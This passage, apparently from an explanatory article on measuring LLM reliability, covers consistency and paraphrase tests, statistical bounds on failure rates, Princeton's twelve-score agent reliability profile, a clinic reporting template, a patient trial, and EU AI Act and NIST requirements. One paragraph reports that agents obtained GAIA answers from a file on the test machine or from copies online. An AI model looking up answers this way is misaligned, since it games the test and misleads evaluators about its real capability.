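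Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, replied with a short proof that a probe can satisfy the rule perfectly by detecting any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe assign $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two probabilities are then 1 and 0 for questions that contain "banana", and 0 and 1 for questions that don't. Both terms of the formula are zero in either case.

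They also showed that this happens in practice. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the probe often learned which word was present instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, they added the opinion of a character named Alice to the text, and the probe tended to learn her opinion.

The proof leaves open the possibility that the method sometimes works. A probe can learn only a property that it can read from the activations, and truth may sometimes be the easiest such property to find, which would explain the good results of Burns and colleagues. But in those cases the method succeeds because of how the model represents the question, not because of the rule. The rule can't separate true from false by itself, because a probe that reverses every answer satisfies it equally well.

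A paraphrase test requires only that a model's answer depend on a question's meaning, not its wording. For 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, $2^{100}$ different sets of answers would pass, and only one of them is entirely correct. Checking answers to linked questions against each other rules out some of the incorrect sets, but a developer who trains a model to pass such checks still needs a reason to think it will settle on the correct one.

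### When gains in consistency carry over to accuracy

Consistency training raises accuracy when its targets are right more often than the answers they replace. Developers can reasonably expect this when the targets come from a written policy or a more accurate model, or when the plain wording reliably gets better answers than the adversarial ones. Majority voting should help on subjects where the model is usually right and its errors vary, but it should lower accuracy where most wordings produce the same mistake, as they might if a dosing guideline changed after the model's training data was collected. Developers can check the targets before training by having an expert grade a sample of them.

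Even when consistency training succeeds, it makes later consistency scores less informative, because the remaining errors no longer show up as contradictions. In the finance test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, a bank whose staff checked only the inconsistent answers would catch 35 of the 87 errors in every 1,000 answers and miss the other 52.

Suppose training makes every answer consistent and corrects 10 of the 35 errors. Accuracy rises from 91.3% to 92.3%. But the bank's staff no longer have any contradictions to check, so the remaining 25 errors also reach customers, raising the total that do from 52 to 77. Training would have to correct all 35 to keep that total at 52.

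## What must be measured besides consistency before a model is called reliable?

If a model gets through a paraphrase test without a contradiction, it probably contradicts itself rarely on similar questions and wordings. The more independent cases the evaluator tried, the rarer they can conclude contradictions are. But the model could still be wrong often, because the test doesn't measure accuracy.

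### What a clean result supports

Suppose a model contradicts itself on a share $p$ of all cases. The chance that an evaluator sees no contradiction in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 240 clean cases, the number in CAI-Bench, the bound is $3/240 = 1.25\%$. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. One contradictory case among the 240 would raise the bound to about 2%. Both figures come from the Clopper-Pearson bound, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that it holds for independent trials.

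The nine wordings of each question in CAI-Bench aren't independent trials, because a model that knows the daily limit for paracetamol will probably get it right in most of them. Putting all 2,160 rows into the formula would therefore give a bound that is too low (0.14%). *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, recommends analysing results by item for this reason and cites a correction from survey sampling called the design effect. If $\rho$ is the correlation between rows of the same case, the nine rows for each case count as $9/(1 + 8\rho)$ independent rows.

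| Correlation between rows of a case | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,160 | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 831 | 0.36% |
| 0.5 | 432 | 0.69% |
| 1 | 240 | 1.25% |

A clean result gives no way to estimate $\rho$, because every row has the same score. Miller's standard error formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) allows for related questions, but it gives zero when all scores are equal, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is known exactly. *Position* (2025) warns against error bars of this type on test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. The safe choice is to count cases rather than rows, though even 240 may overstate the number of independent cases. CAI-Bench has 12 cases in each of its 20 domains, and if results within a domain have a correlation of 0.1, the 240 cases are equivalent to about 114 independent ones and the bound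 rises to 2.6%.

The bound also covers only questions and wordings like those the evaluator sampled. It would apply to a clinic's patients if the evaluator had drawn the cases at random from their messages, but it might not if a benchmark's author wrote them. A deliberate search can also find failures that random sampling misses, as it did with chess engines. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested three small models on arithmetic problems generated from templates, and the models failed at disproportionately high rates on a small set of them. If such a set makes up 0.5% of patients' questions, a random sample of 240 will include none of it about 30% of the time.

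If a clinic's patients send 400 questions a day, a model with a 1.25% failure rate would contradict itself on five of them when asked each in nine wordings. Each patient sends only one wording, so probably fewer than five would get a wrong answer as a result. Errors that the model repeats in every wording are a bigger worry, and the test can't detect them. In the finance test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 5.8% of the consistent answers were wrong. At that rate, a model that never contradicted itself would give the clinic's patients about 23 wrong answers a day.

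The same formula can give an upper bound on the rate of wrong answers, but an expert has to mark the answers. If a pharmacist marks the answers to 240 independent questions and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1.25%. To support a claim of 99.9% accuracy, she would need 3,000 correct answers in a row, and for 99.999% she would need 300,000.

### Twelve scores instead of one

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of twelve scores for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The profile's four dimensions come from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

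| Dimension | Question | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of a task turn out alike? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does accuracy survive a change of conditions? | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent know when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often and how badly does it break its rules? | Compliance, severity of harm |

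To measure outcome consistency, the researchers ran each task five times with the same wording. Each task scores $(2s - 1)^2$, where $s$ is the share of its runs that succeed, and outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks.

An agent that succeeds on every attempt at a task scores 1. One failure in five attempts lowers the score to 0.36, and two failures lower it to 0.04. For example, an airline's agent that approves the same refund on three attempts and denies it on two would score 0.04.

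Prompt robustness is the score for reworded instructions. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, and the researchers compared accuracy before and after:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy on original wording}},\ 1\right)$$

They tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. The table shows the scores of four agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over both benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores.

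| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Predictability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall score | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Lowest outcome consistency | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Lowest accuracy | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The least accurate of the 15 agents fails five tasks in six but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. An evaluator who saw only the consistency scores would prefer it to GPT-5.5. The predictability column shows that this agent's confidence in its work was a poor guide to whether it had succeeded.

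Over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Most agents recovered well from simulated tool failures, but rewording the instructions hurt some of them much more than others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Newer models, particularly Claude models, were better calibrated, which means their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, hardly improved on GAIA. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which results to check.

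### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score as

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

where a violation of low severity counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. They keep this score out of the overall average because an agent can behave well 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. If one task in a hundred ends in a violation of high severity, the safety score is 0.99, which would *raise* the average of nearly any agent. They recommend treating safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet.

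This is a good reason, but it also applies to the safety score, which is an average too. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks also scores $1 - 0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.99$. The first agent might delete a patient's records while the second makes small mistakes with forms. A hospital would need to see the number of severe violations, which the researchers report for τ-bench. The most common violations on τ-bench were incorrect charges and refunds.

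### Consistent failure and other weak points

An agent that fails every task on every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, according to Princeton University's *Methodology* page. If it also reports zero confidence every time, it gets a perfect score for predictability. Its robustness is undefined because the formula divides by accuracy, which is zero.

Rabanser and colleagues respond that evaluators should report both reliability and accuracy, because reliability describes how a system fails and accuracy measures how often. They point out that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix, or to keep away from those tasks, than one that fails at random. This predictability helps a developer who has an answer key, but not a patient who has no way to check the answer she gets.

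They also describe the twelve scores as independent of accuracy, which isn't quite true of outcome consistency. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success on every run of every task. Over five runs, it would score about 0.20 if that chance is 50%, but 0.56 if it is 16.7% and 0.71 if it is 90%. Part of the least accurate agent's high score therefore comes from failing so often.

The formula has changed once. The February 2026 preprint mistakenly gave zero to any task on which the five runs were not unanimous, an error that four readers independently spotted. The old score was therefore the share of tasks with unanimous results. It is harsher than the current score but easy to interpret, and a hospital might reasonably prefer it.

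Prompt robustness compares two averages, so gains on some questions cancel losses on others, as happened when Faghih and colleagues paraphrased benchmark questions. This may explain why the agent with the least consistent outcomes had the best prompt robustness. Neither score compares the answers themselves, so two different wrong answers count as the same result. The profile also excludes adversarial attacks, so it can't replace a test with wordings chosen to cause errors.

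The evidence is also weak in places. An agent that never failed on the 26 τ-bench tasks could still have a true failure rate of about 11%. The trend over time is based on 15 models from three companies, and *GYROval* notes that significance tests on panels of 11 to 20 models give too many false positives. While preparing the final version, the team found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file on the test machine or from websites that host copies, and blocked access to both. Neither accuracy nor consistency scores would have revealed this problem, because an agent that looks up the answer gets it right however the question is worded.

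A more basic objection is that a sufficiently accurate model is automatically consistent, which would make separate reliability scores unnecessary. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle in *New Paper*, a blog post about the work. They estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before separate reliability scores became unnecessary, and they doubt that current agents are on track to reach that level. If they are right, proving that an agent had reached it would take thousands to hundreds of thousands of independent tasks.

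### A minimum report for a clinic

The Princeton scores suit agents in general. A clinic that wants to use a model for one purpose can be more specific, because it knows what its patients ask and can have pharmacists write the correct answers. Suppose it draws 1,000 questions at random from patients' messages and tests each in the patient's own words and four rewordings. A minimum report might look like this, with invented results:

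| Measure | Result | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The model answers 900 questions and refers 100 to staff | Blanket refusal |
| Errors among answers | 36 of 900 are wrong (4%) | Mistakes that never vary |
| Strict accuracy | 780 of 1,000 are right in every wording | Right answers that depend on wording |
| Severity | 3 of the 36 errors could seriously harm a patient | Rare disasters behind a good average |
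| Calibration and discrimination | 12 of the 600 most confident answers are wrong, and 24 of the other 300 | Confidence that can't guide checking |
| Flip rate above repeat noise | 4% between wordings, 1.5% between identical repeats | Sensitivity to wording |
| Patients' decisions | 71% choose the right next step with the model, 70% without | Advice that people can't use |

The severity row matters more than the 4% flip rate, which looks good but is the only figure a paraphrase test would produce. Three serious errors in 1,000 questions would mean about 1.2 a day at 400 questions a day, and because the sample contains so few errors, the true figure could be as high as three a day. CAI-Bench's severity weights wouldn't provide this information, because they describe how critical the question is, not how harmful the model's answer was.

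Pharmacists could check the 300 less confident answers, which contain 24 of the 36 errors. The three serious errors may not be among those 24, so the clinic should report severity separately for the answers that nobody will check. How many questions the model should decline depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a referral.

The clinic could set lower standards if a pharmacist approved every answer before it reached a patient. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. The two uses do need different thresholds, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of good answers in a row may stop reading them closely.

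Every figure in the report also needs a margin of error. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for software engineering, requires reports to give the average quality of a system's output, its stability across runs, and the uncertainty of both. A vendor could publish any of three scores for the system in the paper's hypothetical example: 0.658 from a single run, 0.328 from the average over 100 runs, or 0.931 from the best of ten.

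Comparing two models takes more questions than many evaluators expect. By the standard formula, which the *evalci* library (2026) also uses, a clinic needs about 1,900 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 4% and 6%. Asking each question several times doesn't reduce that number much, because repeated answers to one question aren't independent.

### When patients used the models

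A randomised trial shows why developers shouldn't leave out the last row of the table, even though it is the most expensive to fill in. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they would normally consult.

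When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Part of the reason is that people described the scenarios incompletely and didn't always take up a correct suggestion. A paraphrase test would miss both problems. Its wordings all contain the facts the model needs, because otherwise they wouldn't have the same correct answer, and the test ends with the model's reply. Neither exam-style questions nor simulated patients played by a language model predicted the failures with real people.

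In one case, wording did seem to matter. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. A good set of paraphrases might have exposed that contradiction before anyone used the model.

The three models date from 2024, and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than dealing with a real illness. A newer model that asks more questions before giving advice might do much better. But the trial shows that a model's accuracy can be a poor estimate of what its users achieve, and a consistency score is an even less direct estimate because it doesn't measure accuracy. A clinic can run a smaller version of the trial by randomly assigning volunteers to use the model or their usual source of advice, then scoring what they decide to do.

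### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some medical devices, credit scoring and tools that help judges, but not every assistant that answers medical or legal questions. Once the rules for this category apply, providers will have to design their systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

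Consistency here means maintaining those levels over time, not giving matching answers to different wordings. A model that gave the same wrong dose for every wording would give matching answers but fail the accuracy requirement. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. CAI Strain can't supply that figure because it has no term for correctness.

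A paraphrase test is still useful evidence for another part of the article, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Results with adversarial wordings may also help show that a system resists users' attempts to manipulate it. The compliance document that *contradish* exports could therefore support one section of a provider's file, but it would provide no evidence for the accuracy section.

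NIST's voluntary risk management framework calls for demonstrating that a system is valid as well as reliable, and for documenting how far the results can be expected to hold outside the test conditions. It also calls for evaluators to pair accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent expected use. A consistency score computed without an answer key, from hand-written adversarial wordings, meets none of these recommendations.

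NIST is also drafting AI 800-2, its guidance on benchmark evaluations, which focuses on what models can do. In a comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers note that NIST treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated runs and reworded prompts a basic requirement, and to warn against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability or assuming that a more accurate model is more reliable.

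Neither Article 15 nor the NIST framework sets a numerical pass mark, so a clinic has to decide for itself how many serious errors per thousand questions it will accept. Joseph's threshold of 0.20 for a model that is "safe to ship" does not help with that decision.
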